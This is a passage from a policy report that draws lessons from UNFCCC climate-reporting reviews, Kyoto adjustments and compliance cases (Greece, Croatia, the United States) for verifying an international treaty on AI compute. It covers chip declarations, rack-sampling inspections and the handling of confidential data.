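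Different teams can also interpret the same rule differently. Climate reviewers deal with this partly through advisory groups. For example, a team unsure how to apply the IPCC Guidelines to forests can describe the problem to a panel of specialists without naming the country, and then make its own decision. The lead reviewers settle recurring questions at their yearly meeting. In May 2026 they considered countries whose emissions projections used older data than the inventory they had just submitted. The rules didn't make clear whether this was a fault, and the lead reviewers decided that it is not, according to UNFCCC.

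Compute reviewers would face many such questions in the early years. One team might count chips that a state had sent abroad for repair, while another left them out. If the teams were reviewing rival states, each government would suspect favouritism. An advisory group that considered anonymised cases could prevent some of these disputes, but if the treaty had only a few members, a detailed description of the problem might still identify the country.

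### Desk, centralised and in-country reviews

A team can work in three ways. In a desk review, the experts stay at home and consult by email and video call. In a centralised review, they meet in one place, usually Bonn, and examine several countries' reports. In an in-country review, they travel to the country and spend the week with the people who compiled its report. The table uses the team sizes that Hanle and colleagues gave for inventory reviews in 2019.

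| Format | Typical team | Experts per country | When the Paris rules allow or require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | 12 experts for two countries | 6 | At most once in five years, and never for a first report |
| Centralised | 15–17 experts for three countries | 5–6 | Whenever neither of the other formats applies |
| In-country | 6 experts for one country | 6 | For the first report, for at least two reports in ten years, and when the country or the previous team asks for it |

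An in-country team for an inventory consists of one expert each for energy, industry, agriculture, land use and waste, plus a generalist. The three formats needed about the same number of experts per country, so a centralised review needs fewer people only if each expert takes on two countries. Desk reviews avoid travel, but Hanle and colleagues found that experts struggled to get information from the country and to put aside their normal work. Many preferred to travel. Experts on a desk review also don't get the daily allowance that others may receive for a week away.

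PATPA notes that a report on whether a country has met its target must have an in-country review, but developing countries that need flexibility can choose a centralised review instead, even for their first report. They do not have to explain what capacity they lack. The lead reviewers confirmed in May 2026 that the choice is simply noted in the introduction to the review report.

Of the 82 reviews on the UNFCCC's list, 65 were in-country and 17 centralised. China, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan all had centralised reviews. The experts who reviewed China's first report met in Bonn in September 2025. The United States was not on the list, so neither of the two countries that would matter most to an AI treaty had received a visiting team under the Paris rules.

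For emissions, this is a limited loss. Experts in Bonn can read the same documents and repeat the same calculations as experts in Beijing, though they have less chance to question the staff behind them. For compute, a similar exception would let a state with large data centres avoid having its chips counted. Negotiators could allow centralised reviews for countries below a compute threshold, provided that they did not rely only on the countries' own declarations to decide which qualified.

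Group reviews might suit the smallest holders of compute. In May 2026 the secretariat reviewed Burkina Faso, Malawi, Niger and Rwanda together in Kigali, and trained five people from each country there in the reporting software. In *Acquired experience and lessons learned from 2024 and 2025 reviews*, Jean presents this as preparation for the countries' second reports. Countries with a few university clusters could learn to declare them in the same way.

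### What a visiting team examines

Under the 2014 rules, in-country teams should follow the inventory's "paper trail" from data collection to the reported emissions. If a country reported burning 11.2 million tonnes of coal, the energy expert might ask for the returns that power stations sent to the statistics office, check that the office added them up correctly, and find the laboratory analyses behind the emission factor. If two plants sent no returns, the expert would want to know who estimated their coal use and how.

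The team also looks at how the agency checks its own work. Quality control means the routine checks that compilers make as they go, such as confirming units and comparing totals. Quality assurance means a review by people who did not help compile the figures. The team would expect a record of both, showing any problems found and whether they were corrected.

Finally, it examines the national institutions behind the figures, checking who is responsible for each part, how data reach the agency and whether the agency keeps proper archives. These arrangements matter because a correct figure may depend on one official's private spreadsheet. UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026) summarizes countries' experience. Many reported relying on a few trained people, which leaves them vulnerable when staff leave, and many also relied heavily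 on foreign consultants.

According to the UNFCCC newsletter, the first reports and reviews of Andorra, Guyana, Kazakhstan, Panama, South Africa and Türkiye revealed a shared weakness in collecting national data, which left inventories less complete than they should have been. All six countries stressed the need to analyse uncertainty and strengthen quality control. One unnamed country said in a survey after its review that "we know exactly how to implement the recommendations" because its staff had talked to the team directly. However, the secretariat chose the quotation, and good intentions are easy to express in a survey. The second reports, due at the end of December 2026, will be a better test of whether countries act on the recommendations.

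The same approach would work for much of a compute declaration. Suppose a data centre declares 16,000 H100s. Reviewers could compare the operator's return with purchase invoices, customs entries, repair records and the list of assets it gives its auditors. They could check that the government applied the right conversion factor and did not count the tenants' chips twice. They could also ask whether the ministry has a legal right to demand data from companies, and what it did about those that failed to reply.

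Such a review would find honest mistakes, which would probably be common in the first years. It might also expose a careless lie, because anyone falsifying a declaration would have to make all these records consistent, including some the government doesn't control, such as a foreign supplier's invoices.

One rule from climate reviews would hamper compute reviewers. A team may compare a country's figures with other authoritative sources, and if it finds a significant difference, it should give the country the data it used. If it can't, its report should not include any recommendation based on the comparison. This is fair to the country, which can't defend itself against evidence it has not seen. But evidence of hidden chips may come from an intelligence service or an informant, and neither would want the suspected government to know the details. Reviewers could use such a tip to choose which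 records to request, then base their finding only on those records.

### Experts, staff and money

Before the Paris system started, Hanle and colleagues estimated how many people it would need. In 2017 and 2018 together, 446 experts had carried out 100 reviews of various kinds. They estimated that if every country submitted its first report on time, the secretariat would need about three times that many experts and about 98 review officers, the staff who organise the reviews and support the teams. It had about 25 review officers at the time.

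They allowed for refusals, since on average 28 per cent of invited experts had said no, but they multiplied the number of experts required by a factor of 1.28, which is too low. To fill 100 places when 28 per cent refuse, the secretariat has to invite 100 ÷ 0.72, or 139 people, instead of 128. The pool of qualified experts would therefore have to be somewhat larger than they estimated.

Hanle and colleagues estimate that paying all experts for their travel and time would cost about $4 million a year, some of which the secretariat already spends. Over a two-year cycle with 184 countries, that is about $43,000 per country, excluding the cost of the secretariat's own staff. Three of the four work or have worked for institutions that run or train for climate reporting, and the institute that published the paper offers training, so they had some interest in recommending more of it. The figure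 is still small compared with what countries spend on the policies the reports describe.

The predicted shortage was at first less severe than it might have been, mainly because many countries reported late. Only 88 met the deadline of 31 December 2024. By the end of 2025 the secretariat had completed 50 reviews with more than 300 experts, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency*. The teams have been larger than the six-person teams that review inventories because they also cover climate targets and aid. According to the newsletter, 335 places had been filled in 44 teams by September 2025, or between seven and eight per team.

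The pace then rose, with 32 reviews between late February and mid-May 2026. But Jigme (2026), in *Transparency Outlook*, reports 129 submissions by February, so at least 47 were still waiting for a review in May. The second round of reports is due before the first has been fully dealt with.

Finding reviewers has also become harder. The newsletter reports that more experts from industrialised countries are declining invitations because they lack money or time, which makes it difficult to assemble the balanced teams the rules require. To save on flights, the secretariat now gives priority to experts from the same region as the country under review. This is sensible for emissions, but a compute treaty would have to be more careful, because neighbours are often rivals or allies and a reviewer from either might not seem impartial.

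Much of the money comes from voluntary contributions that governments pay into a trust fund for supplementary activities. In 2024 and 2025 the fund received 60 per cent of the €215.6 million its projects needed, while the core budget, to which all parties are expected to contribute, received its full amount, according to UNFCCC. The fund's budget for 2026 and 2027 is much smaller, at €137.6 million, and 54.1 per cent of it had arrived by 30 June 2026, according to UNFCCC (2026), which is not alarming a quarter of the way through the period. The core budget looked weaker, with 67 per cent of the year's €40.8 million paid by mid-year.

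These totals cover far more than reviews, and the share received varies significantly between projects (UNFCCC, 2026). In May, the lead reviewers noted that the secretariat's plans for reviews in the rest of 2026 and in 2027 depended on supplementary money. A few governments could therefore slow the whole system down, without breaking any rule, by not volunteering to pay.

A compute treaty could avoid this weakness, because checking the equipment would cost little compared with the equipment itself. In 2025, 16 H100-equivalents cost about $500,000, so 150,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $4.7 billion. A $4.3 million review, a hundred times as expensive as the climate one, would add less than 0.1 per cent to this. The treaty could charge each state a fee for every H100-equivalent it declared. A fee of $10 a year on 15 million of them would raise $150 million a year, several times the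 UNFCCC's core budget. The fee would give states a slight incentive to declare less, but the saving would be tiny compared with the value of the chips.

Even with funding, training qualified reviewers would take time. The trial period for inventory reviews covered the reports due in 2000 and 2001. Hanle and colleagues recommend more such pilots and note that new reviewers need a lot of practice even after passing their exams. Governments could practise on a few volunteers' data centres before a treaty took effect, just as climate reviewers practised calculating adjustments before the Kyoto Protocol's limits began to apply.

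### From offices to data halls

A climate team normally works in government offices. It may hear from a power company, but the rules give it no right to enter a power station and read the meters. The visit requires the country's consent and takes place on dates agreed months ahead. This is enough for emissions, where only the records remain to be checked. Proposals for verifying AI agreements go much further, and the table compares the four main ones with the climate visit.

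| Scheme | Who checks | How they check |
|---|---|---|
| Climate in-country review | Experts from other countries | Question officials and examine records |
| MIRI draft treaty | Other parties to the treaty | Visit sites, compare them with the documents and carry out challenge inspections |
| Scher and Thiergart | International inspectors | Count chips in data centres and install cameras |
| Baker and colleagues | A government body or third party | Interview staff and use monitoring devices, whistleblowers and intelligence |
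| Harack and colleagues | States, checking one another | Use special hardware in data centres and a facility that all sides have verified |

In arms control, a state that suspects another of breaking the rules can demand to visit a particular place. This is called a challenge inspection, and the other state has agreed in advance to accept it. In climate review, the country can turn down or postpone each visit. Both systems require governments to consent, but under a treaty with challenge inspections they would consent once, when they joined, before they had anything specific to hide.

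Access to the halls matters because documents can all agree and still be wrong. Suppose the invented data centre did buy 16,000 H100s and installed them in 500 racks of 32. Its owner later moves 25 racks, holding 800 chips, to an unregistered building. The invoices, customs entries and asset list are all genuine and still add up to 16,000. The electricity bill falls by about 5 per cent, but a slow month could also explain that, so reviewers in a ministry meeting room would find nothing wrong.

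An inspector in the hall could find the empty racks without opening all 500. If inspectors open n racks at random out of N, and k of them are empty, the chance that they miss every empty one is

chance of missing = C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b racks from a. With ten racks opened, the inspectors would miss all 25 empty ones about 60 per cent of the time. With 50 opened, or one in ten, the chance of missing them falls to about 7 per cent.

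A larger site would favour the owner. In a hall with 5,000 racks, the same 25 would be only 0.5 per cent, and inspectors who opened 50 racks would miss them nearly four times out of five. To be as likely to find 800 missing chips as at the smaller site, inspectors would again have to open about one rack in ten, or 500. The parties to the treaty would first need to decide how many missing chips matter, because the number of racks to open depends on it.

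Suppose that a country has 150,000 chips in racks of 32, or about 4,700 racks, and that a pair of inspectors needs 15 minutes to open a rack and record the serial numbers. Checking a tenth of the racks would take about 29 person-days. A team of six, the size of a climate review team, has 30 person-days in a five-day week, so it could just finish the checks. It would have almost no time left to travel between sites or review documents, so a country of that size would need at least two teams.

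Counting alone can also fail. The climate timetable gives the host at least 14 weeks' notice, long enough to refill a hall with borrowed chips. If inspectors visited one site on Monday and another on Thursday, the operator could move the same racks between them by lorry. Inspectors would need to arrive at short notice, compare serial numbers between sites, and either visit several sites on the same day or leave seals and cameras behind. Operators would object that the inspectors and cameras could expose their secrets.

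Even a perfect count covers only the buildings on the list. To find the unregistered building with the 25 racks, reviewers would have to start from the chip balance, satellite images or a tip. They would then need the right to visit a site the state had not declared, which climate reviewers do not have. Among the proposals in the table, the challenge inspections in the MIRI draft come closest to providing that right.

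Inspectors in turn would depend on document reviewers, because counting racks would not show whether 3,000 missing chips had gone to a scrapyard, whether a ministry's estimate for small clusters was reasonable, or whether two states had declared the same equipment. A compute treaty could assign these questions to a review team like the one used for greenhouse gas inventories, and send it the inspectors' counts before it wrote its report. If the two groups worked separately, each might assume that the other had checked the chips that appear in the records but not in the data hall.

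## Settling disputes and handling missing reports

Some states dispute what reviewers find, some ignore it, and a few send no report. Remedies under the climate treaties have ranged from published advice to suspension from emissions trading.

### Recommendations and replies

Under the 2014 review rules, a team that finds a breach of a mandatory requirement recommends a correction in its published report. If the state disagrees, the report also includes the state's objection. If three successive reviews find the same problem and the state has done nothing about it, the team adds a prominent notice. If a state does not supply the information needed to check an estimate, the team presumes that the estimate breaks the rules.

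The presumption would be the most useful of these remedies for compute. In the chip balance, 15,000 H100-equivalents were missing from a hypothetical state's declaration. If silence had no consequences, a government hiding the chips would do best not to answer. Reviewers should therefore assume that the chips still work and are still in the country until the state produces scrapyard receipts or export papers.

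None of these remedies forces a state to do anything. In May 2026 the lead reviewers discussed states that omit the mandatory emissions tables. According to UNFCCC, the review team should recommend that the state submit them. Such advice helps a government that wants to improve but lacks trained staff, but it would hardly worry one that was concealing a data centre. The prominent notice would also come late. If a compute treaty copied the three-review rule and reviewed states every second year, a fault first found in 2030 would not receive a notice until 2034.

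### How Kyoto reviewers replaced a state's figure

Kyoto reviewers could replace a state's estimate with their own, a procedure called an adjustment. They could do this only if the estimate was missing or the state had not followed the IPCC's methods, and only after giving the state a chance to correct the problem. The rules are in decision 20/CMP.1, which is reproduced in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2006).

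The team had to send the state a list of problems within 25 weeks of the inventory's due date. The state then had six weeks to answer or supply a better estimate. If a problem remained, the team had eight weeks to calculate an adjustment and draft its report, and the state had four more weeks to accept or reject the result. A dispute over an inventory due in April could therefore last until the following February.

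Because time was short, the rules told teams to keep the calculation simple and not to hunt for national data that the state had not provided. Where only one part of an estimate was wrong, such as the emission factor, the team replaced only that part. Otherwise it chose from five methods, in this order of preference:

| Order | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The IPCC's default Tier 1 method | Multiply the number of cattle by the default emissions per animal |
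| 2 | Extrapolation of the state's own estimates | Extend a reliable series for cement into the missing year |
| 3 | Extrapolation or interpolation with a related statistic | Scale the last good estimate for waste by population growth |
| 4 | Correlation with another gas or category | Work out the methane from burning fuel from the carbon dioxide |
| 5 | The average rate in similar countries | Multiply the state's population by those countries' waste emissions per person |

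There were exceptions. Extrapolation came first if the state had a reliable series with no more than two years missing. For total carbon dioxide from fuel, teams preferred the reference approach, which starts from the national fuel supply.

The team then multiplied its result by a conservativeness factor, which tilted the figure against the state:

M × CF = adjusted estimate

M is the team's estimate, or the part of the state's calculation that the team replaced, and CF is the factor. For 2008 to 2012, the years when the limits applied, CF was above 1 to avoid understating emissions. For the base year, usually 1990, it was below 1, because each state's limit was a percentage of its base-year emissions and an inflated base year would have allowed it to emit more later. The size of the factor depended on how uncertain the data were.

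| Uncertainty | CF for the base year | CF for 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Over 10% and up to 30% | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Over 30% and up to 50% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Over 50% and up to 100% | 0.82 | 1.21 |
| Over 100% | 0.73 | 1.37 |

These values are the 25th and 75th percentiles of a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve that never falls below zero. The factors for 2008–2012 fit the formula

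CF = (1 + u)^0.344

where u is a representative uncertainty for the row, such as 0.4 for the third. The base-year factors are the reciprocals. The exponent is 0.6745 ÷ 1.96, because the 75th percentile of a normal distribution is 0.6745 standard deviations above the middle and the edge of the 95 per cent range is 1.96 above it. The caution is moderate. If the team's own estimate is in the middle of the likely range, true emissions will still exceed the adjusted figure about one time in four.

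Suppose a country had 2 million dairy cows in both 1990 and 2010. It reports 110 kilograms of methane per cow for 1990 and 80 for 2010, but has no evidence for either number, so the reviewers use a default of 100 kilograms for both years. The tables in decision 20/CMP.1 give factors of 0.89 and 1.12 for methane from digestion in cattle and other livestock.

| Year | Reported methane (tonnes) | With the default | Adjusted estimate |
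|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 220,000 | 200,000 | 178,000 |
| 2010 | 160,000 | 200,000 | 224,000 |

The country claimed a fall of 27 per cent, the default shows no change, and the adjusted figures show a rise of 26 per cent. The team would adjust the 1990 figure during a special initial review and the other figure at a different time. An adjustment could never help the country, because the rules forbade lowering its estimate for 2008–2012 or raising its base-year estimate.

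A state could replace an adjusted figure for 2008–2012 with a better one of its own if it did so by the time it filed its inventory for 2012 and reviewers accepted the new figure. Base-year adjustments became permanent once the state's limit was final. According to the UNFCCC, adjustments were meant to give states an incentive to produce complete and accurate inventories. A state whose figures had been adjusted still had to estimate them properly.

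The same method could fill gaps in a compute declaration under a treaty that capped compute. In the earlier example, Site C was estimated from its power supply to hold 10,000 H100-equivalents, with an uncertainty of 80 per cent. Kyoto's factor for that range is 1.21, so reviewers would enter 12,100. If the owner then let inspectors in and they counted 9,000, the state would reduce its declared total by 3,100, which gives it a good reason to want the site inspected.

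However, an owner with 20,000 H100-equivalents in the building would gladly accept an adjusted figure of 12,100 and keep inspectors out. Adjustments deter carelessness better than they deter concealment, because a state that knows the true figure can choose between it and the adjusted one, whichever is lower. For large sites, reviewers should use an adjusted figure only until inspectors get in, and treat continued refusal as a breach in itself.

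### Greece loses its trading rights

If a state rejected an adjustment, or a review team found that the state had broken a mandatory rule of the Protocol, the case went to the Compliance Committee. The committee's enforcement branch had ten members, who did not represent their governments. A finding against a state needed three-quarters of the votes, including a majority of the members from industrialised countries and a majority of the others.

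Greece was the first state the branch suspended. The deciding factor was the reviewers' doubts about the office that produced its figures. In the first half of 2007, technical responsibility for the inventory moved from a contractor to the environment ministry, and by early 2008 part of it had passed to another contractor. The reviewers could not meet the incoming staff and learned too little about how the old team had passed on its knowledge. Greece also filed the inventory due in April 2007 more than seven months late.

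The table follows the case through the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2008) and its *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 December 2007 | The secretariat receives the reviewers' question about Greece |
| 4–5 March 2008 | The enforcement branch holds a hearing at Greece's request |
| 6 March | The branch makes a preliminary finding of non-compliance |
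| 17 April | The branch confirms the finding and suspends Greece from emissions trading and the two schemes for project credits |
| 17 October | A new review team reports, after a visit, that the Greek system works |
| 27 October | Greece submits a revised plan and asks for reinstatement |
| 13 November | The branch restores Greece's rights |

At the hearing, Greece described its new arrangements. The branch acknowledged the progress but wanted reviewers to visit again and examine an inventory the new office had produced. Filing the next inventory on time would not be enough, because that wouldn't prove the office could keep working through another change of staff. The final vote was eight to one. By November, ministry staff were to stay involved throughout the new contractor's five-year contract, deputies could cover for people who left, and the ministry kept its own archive.

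The branch took 16 weeks to suspend Greece, and Greece was back in the market seven months later. This is encouraging, though Greece had started reorganising before the suspension, and hiring and training staff is much easier than admitting to hidden chips. The choice of experts would cause trouble in a compute treaty. Two of the four who advised the branch had served on the team that raised the complaint. They knew the case well, but a government accused of hiding a data centre would not regard such experts as neutral.

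The treaty's drafters would also need to consider the voting rule. If finding a country in violation of a compute treaty required majorities among both the United States' partners and China's, neither side could reach that finding against the other's members alone, but each could block findings against its own.

### Croatia and the power stations next door

Reviewers could not settle Croatia's case by checking calculations. In 1990 Croatia was part of Yugoslavia and got some of its electricity from power stations in other republics. Those republics later became separate countries, so under the territorial rule the power stations' emissions did not count as Croatia's. In 2006 the parties to the Convention allowed Croatia to add 3.5 million tonnes to its 1990 emissions of 31.7 million tonnes as compensation.

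The addition would have given Croatia about 16.6 million tonnes of extra emission rights (3.5 × 0.95 × 5), because its Kyoto limit was 95 per cent of its base-year emissions in each of five years. Reviewers questioned whether a decision under the Convention could change a limit under the Protocol. In November 2009 the enforcement branch ruled that it could not.

In *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch* (UNFCCC, 2010), the government replied that the Protocol grew out of the Convention and that the branch should have read the two together. It also named six other states, including Poland and Iceland, that had received flexibility through Convention decisions and used it under the Protocol without objection. The branch had already answered that securing equal treatment was outside its mandate.

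Croatia had little chance of winning its appeal, because only a three-quarters vote of the parties present could override the branch, and even then the case would have gone back to the branch. The ruling stood in the meantime. Croatia withdrew its appeal in August 2011, as UNFCCC's *Withdrawal by Croatia of its appeal against a final decision* (2011) records. According to Climate Case Chart's *Non-compliance procedure of Croatia under the Kyoto Protocol*, Croatia's plan for regaining its rights included withdrawing its disagreement with the reviewers. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee later reinstated Croatia.

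The branch may have read the Protocol correctly, but nobody with the authority to decide whether Croatia had received the same treatment as Poland ever ruled on the question. A compute treaty could produce a similar dispute. Suppose it capped each state's compute at a percentage of what stood on its territory in a base year, and one state had rented most of its capacity abroad that year. That state would ask for a higher base, as Croatia did. The treaty should specify which body decides such requests, because a review team can only report that the rules don't cover them.

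### When reviewers become diplomats

The Compliance Committee also had a facilitative branch to help states that were struggling to comply. In *The Desirability of Depoliticization*, Huggins (2015) argues that this branch was bypassed in practice and that review teams took over much of its work. A few technical experts conducted ad hoc diplomacy with governments, which in her view made the process less reliable and consistent. She would confine the teams to technical and procedural tasks and leave facilitation to the branch, where states have guarantees of due process.

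The teams also decided which problems the committee heard about, and Zahar, another legal scholar, describes this discretion as broad. Two teams could find the same fault in two countries, and one might persuade the government to fix it quietly while the other reported it and set off a suspension. If this happened with the United States and China, few people would believe the difference was accidental.

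Informal help can be useful. Most of the cases that reached the enforcement branch concerned weak national institutions, which states soon repaired, and an informal conversation could probably have solved some of them sooner. A compute treaty could keep these conversations but limit the review team's discretion. For example, any chip balance still more than 5 per cent short after a set number of weeks would go to the compliance body automatically, whatever the team thought of the government's explanation.

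The Protocol was much less effective against a state that missed its target. For every tonne above its limit, a state had to give up 1.3 tonnes of its allowance in the next period. Canada was on course to exceed its limit by a wide margin and withdrew from the Protocol in 2011. Huggins notes that heavy criticism followed. Suspension had worked on Greece because Greece wanted to stay in the market, whereas Canada could avoid its penalty by leaving the Protocol.

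### The Paris committee

The Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee (PAICC) cannot suspend or fine anyone. It can take up a case on its own initiative if a state fails to submit a mandatory report. If a state submits a poor report, the committee may discuss "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the reporting rules, but only if the state agrees.

The committee has yet to settle what those words mean. It planned to continue working on criteria at its July meeting (PAICC, 2026, slide presentation), and its *Provisional Agenda and Annotations* (2026) lists the identification of such cases again for September. The lead reviewers have offered to help, since the committee has to base its judgement on their teams' recommendations.

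"Significant" and "persistent" are hard to define. It isn't obvious whether misreporting a tenth of a state's emissions once is worse than misreporting a thousandth of them in five consecutive reports. A compute treaty could avoid years of discussion by setting numerical thresholds in its text. For example, a gap could count as significant if it exceeded both 5 per cent of the declared total and 1,000 H100-equivalents, and as persistent if it remained after two reviews. Any such thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, but governments could agree on them more easily before they knew which states would exceed them.

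The committee's record on missing documents is mixed. *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (Changemakr, 2026) reports that 45 countries had not submitted a new climate plan by the July meeting. Twelve of them had ignored the committee's repeated enquiries. The committee's report of that meeting (PAICC, 2026) lists ten parties whose issues it considered resolved. Polite enquiries seem to work on governments that are merely late, but not on those that refuse to answer.

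### A state that files nothing

The United States has become the main test of what happens when a large state stops reporting. Its row is empty in both UNFCCC's *National Inventory Submissions 2025* (2025) and UNFCCC's *National Inventory Submissions 2026* (2026). The other 42 Annex I Parties filed in both years. Russia filed four days late in 2025, on 19 April, and ten weeks late in 2026. One blog stated that Russia did not file in 2025, but the official table records the submission, and the secretariat published its review of the Russian inventory (UNFCCC, 2025) in June 2025.

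The Convention still bound the United States at both deadlines. The country gave notice in January 2025 that it was leaving the Paris Agreement, and its withdrawal took effect a year later (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025). On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the Convention and the IPCC, according to a critical statement from the World Resources Institute, *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (WRI, 2026). The country gave formal notice that it was leaving the Convention on 27 February, and that withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026). It will therefore no longer have to report by the next deadline, in April 2027.

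The missing inventory distorts the group totals. UNFCCC's *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2024* (2026) puts the emissions of "all Annex I Parties", excluding land use and forestry, at 12.82 billion tonnes in 1990 and 8.85 billion in 2024, a fall of 31.0 per cent. These totals leave out the United States, whose last inventory, filed in 2024, put its emissions at about 6.5 billion tonnes in 1990 and 6.3 billion in 2022. If American emissions were the same in 2024 as in 2022, the fall for the whole group would be about 22 per cent.

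Outsiders partly filled the gap. In May 2025 the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, published an inventory it had obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The Environmental Protection Agency had prepared the inventory, but the government had not sent it. Research firms such as the Rhodium Group also publish yearly estimates of American emissions. However, the secretariat does not enter these substitutes in its tables, and review teams cannot question the people who prepared them. The 2025 substitute was also unusually good because civil servants had already done the work. If civil servants stop preparing inventories, later substitutes will be harder to produce.

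Outsiders would have to estimate a country's compute from chip sales and satellite images, and such estimates can be far from the true total. A treaty could still require its secretariat to publish the best outside estimate, clearly labeled as one, for any state that did not report. This would keep the world total meaningful and give the state a reason to supply a better figure.

The secretariat posts inventories as it receives them, even where states disagree about territory. It adds a note to Russia's inventory referring readers to a General Assembly resolution on Crimea, and in 2025 it linked to a Turkish statement about Cyprus's inventory. Compute reviewers could handle declarations that include a data centre in disputed territory the same way, as long as they counted the data centre only once in the world total.

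### When caution has no safe direction

Kyoto's conservativeness factors worked because reviewers always knew which error would benefit the state. A state gained from an overestimate of its emissions in the base year and an underestimate in later years. Whether a state would gain from an overestimate or an underestimate of its compute depends on what the treaty uses the figure for.

| Use of the figure | Who gains by declaring too much | Who gains by declaring too little |
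|---|---|---|
| Cap on compute | Nobody | States near their cap |
| Base year for a later cap | States that expect to grow | Nobody |
| Votes in proportion to compute | Every member | Nobody |
| Fee per H100-equivalent | Nobody | Every member |
| Share needed for entry into force | Ratifiers that want the treaty to start, and outsiders that want to stop it | Outsiders that want it to start without them, and ratifiers that want to delay it |

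Entry into force is the hardest case, because the same false declaration can raise or lower the ratifiers' share of compute, depending on whether the state making it has ratified. Suppose states have declared 100 units of compute worldwide, and ratifiers hold 52 of them. The treaty enters into force only if ratifiers hold at least 50 per cent. If reviewers cannot confirm 6 of the 100 units, excluding those 6 seems cautious.

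| Case | Ratifiers' units | World total | Ratifiers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As declared | 52 | 100 | 52.0% |
| Reviewers strike out 6 units held by ratifiers | 46 | 94 | 48.9% |
| Reviewers strike out 6 units held by outsiders | 52 | 94 | 55.3% |
| An outsider declares 6 units that do not exist | 52 | 106 | 49.1% |

In the second row, the reviewers' caution stops the treaty from taking effect. The ratifiers' total and the world total both fall by 6 units, so the ratifiers' share drops by only about three points, but that is enough to put it below the 50 per cent threshold. In the last row, a state that opposes the treaty blocks it by exaggerating. With a 50 per cent threshold, the outcome depends only on the ratifiers' lead over everyone else, which is 4 units (52 − 48), so any dispute over more than 4 units could decide it.

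Kyoto's upward factor would not help either. If reviewers multiplied the 6 disputed units by 1.12, the ratifiers' share would rise to 52.3 per cent, and they would benefit from their poor records.

Reviewers would do better to ask how many of the disputed units they need to confirm. If 2 of the 6 exist, the ratifiers have 48 units out of 96, which is exactly 50 per cent. Inspectors could therefore settle the matter by finding 2 units, whether or not the other 4 exist. The treaty could require reviewers to calculate the ratifiers' share for every possible outcome of a dispute. If all the results fell on the same side of the threshold, the dispute would not matter. Otherwise, inspectors would visit the disputed sites first.

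States that declare nothing would cause a larger error. Suppose ratifiers hold 40 of the world's 100 units and a state that refuses to report holds 30. If the secretariat leaves that state out, as it does in the emissions totals, the ratifiers have 40 of 70 units, or 57.1 per cent, and the treaty starts even though they hold well under half of the world's compute. A state that opposes the treaty would then have a reason to report, but also a reason to exaggerate. An outside estimate for the missing state would remove most of the error. Even if that estimate were a third too low, at 20 units, the ratifiers' share would be 44.4 per cent, and the treaty would rightly have to wait.

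For the other uses, the treaty could specify which end of the likely range applies. Reviewers would publish a low and a high estimate for each disputed site. The high estimate would count towards caps and fees, and the low one towards votes and base years. A state with poor records would then be at a disadvantage in all four, and could recover what it had lost by letting inspectors in.

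## Reviewing figures that states want to keep secret

When a state keeps inspectors out, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the treaty or protecting a company's trade secrets or a military base. Climate review deals with this by letting states withhold some figures from the public and show reviewers the data behind those figures in private.

### What readers of an inventory see

The Paris rules call for as much detail as possible, but a state may merge categories when the detail would reveal business or military secrets. UNFCCC's *Information sensitivity, classification and handling* explains that the state can also enter C, for "confidential", in a cell or collapse several table rows into one. For example, it may give a single figure for leaks from all oil operations if separate figures for wells and refineries would identify a company. It must give the reason in a box below the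 table.

Merging categories hides the detail but keeps the emissions in the national total. The state must tell the review team which methods, assumptions and data sources it used for the merged categories. Reviewers can then judge whether the methods were suitable even if they never see the figures.

Germany has only three producers of adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon. Umweltbundesamt's *2.B.3*, a chapter of the country's 2025 air-pollutant inventory, covers the plants' emissions of nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide but leaves out how much acid they make. Anyone who knew both the emissions and the emission factor could divide the first by the second to work out production. The greenhouse gas inventory is separate but has the same problem.

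A state could do the same in a compute declaration by publishing its total in H100-equivalents and withholding the number of chips of each model. Analysts would then be unable to recalculate the total by memory or networking speed.

### The code of practice

Reviewers sometimes need the withheld figures. In 2003 the Conference of the Parties adopted UNFCCC's *Code of practice for the treatment of confidential information*, which sets rules for showing reviewers these figures. The secretariat adapted the rules for reviews under the Paris Agreement in UNFCCC's *Information sensitivity, classification and handling procedures* (2025). The table compares the two documents, and its 2003 column includes the office procedures that UNFCCC wrote to put the code into practice.

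| Question | 2003 code | Paris version |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is confidential? | The state | The state |
| How does the state send it? | On paper only, apart from the rest of the inventory | Usually through an encrypted electronic system |
| Who may see it? | Authorised staff, and reviewers who need it and have no conflict of interest | The same, plus consultants on the same terms |
| Can reviewers see it in a desk review? | No | Yes, if the state agrees |
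| How long can they see it? | During the review week | Until the review ends, unless the state keeps the documents |
| What may the report include? | Nothing confidential | Nothing confidential |
| When does the duty of silence end? | It continues after the review, with no end date | The same |

The state is supposed to give a reason for its confidentiality claim, such as a law that protects company data, but neither version lets the reviewers or the secretariat reject the claim. The United States had argued in a submission printed in the UNFCCC's *Views on the treatment of confidential data during the review activities* (2002) that a state's claim should be valid as long as the state gave a reason, at least until the parties agreed on criteria.

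Under both versions, a state shows its confidential data voluntarily. In 2004 the parties asked industrialised states to do so whenever a team requested it at a centralised or in-country review (UNFCCC, *Issues relating to the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories*). Withholding data during a desk review, when the reviewers worked from home, did not count as a fault. If a desk review had already failed because of secrecy, the secretariat was to bring the experts together instead of holding another, if it had the money.

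Under the 2003 procedures, which suited paper documents, staff logged each confidential document, kept it in a locked cabinet reserved for such documents, and never entered its figures in the emissions database. A staff member carried the document in a sealed envelope to reviews in other buildings. Reviewers read it under supervision and could not copy it.

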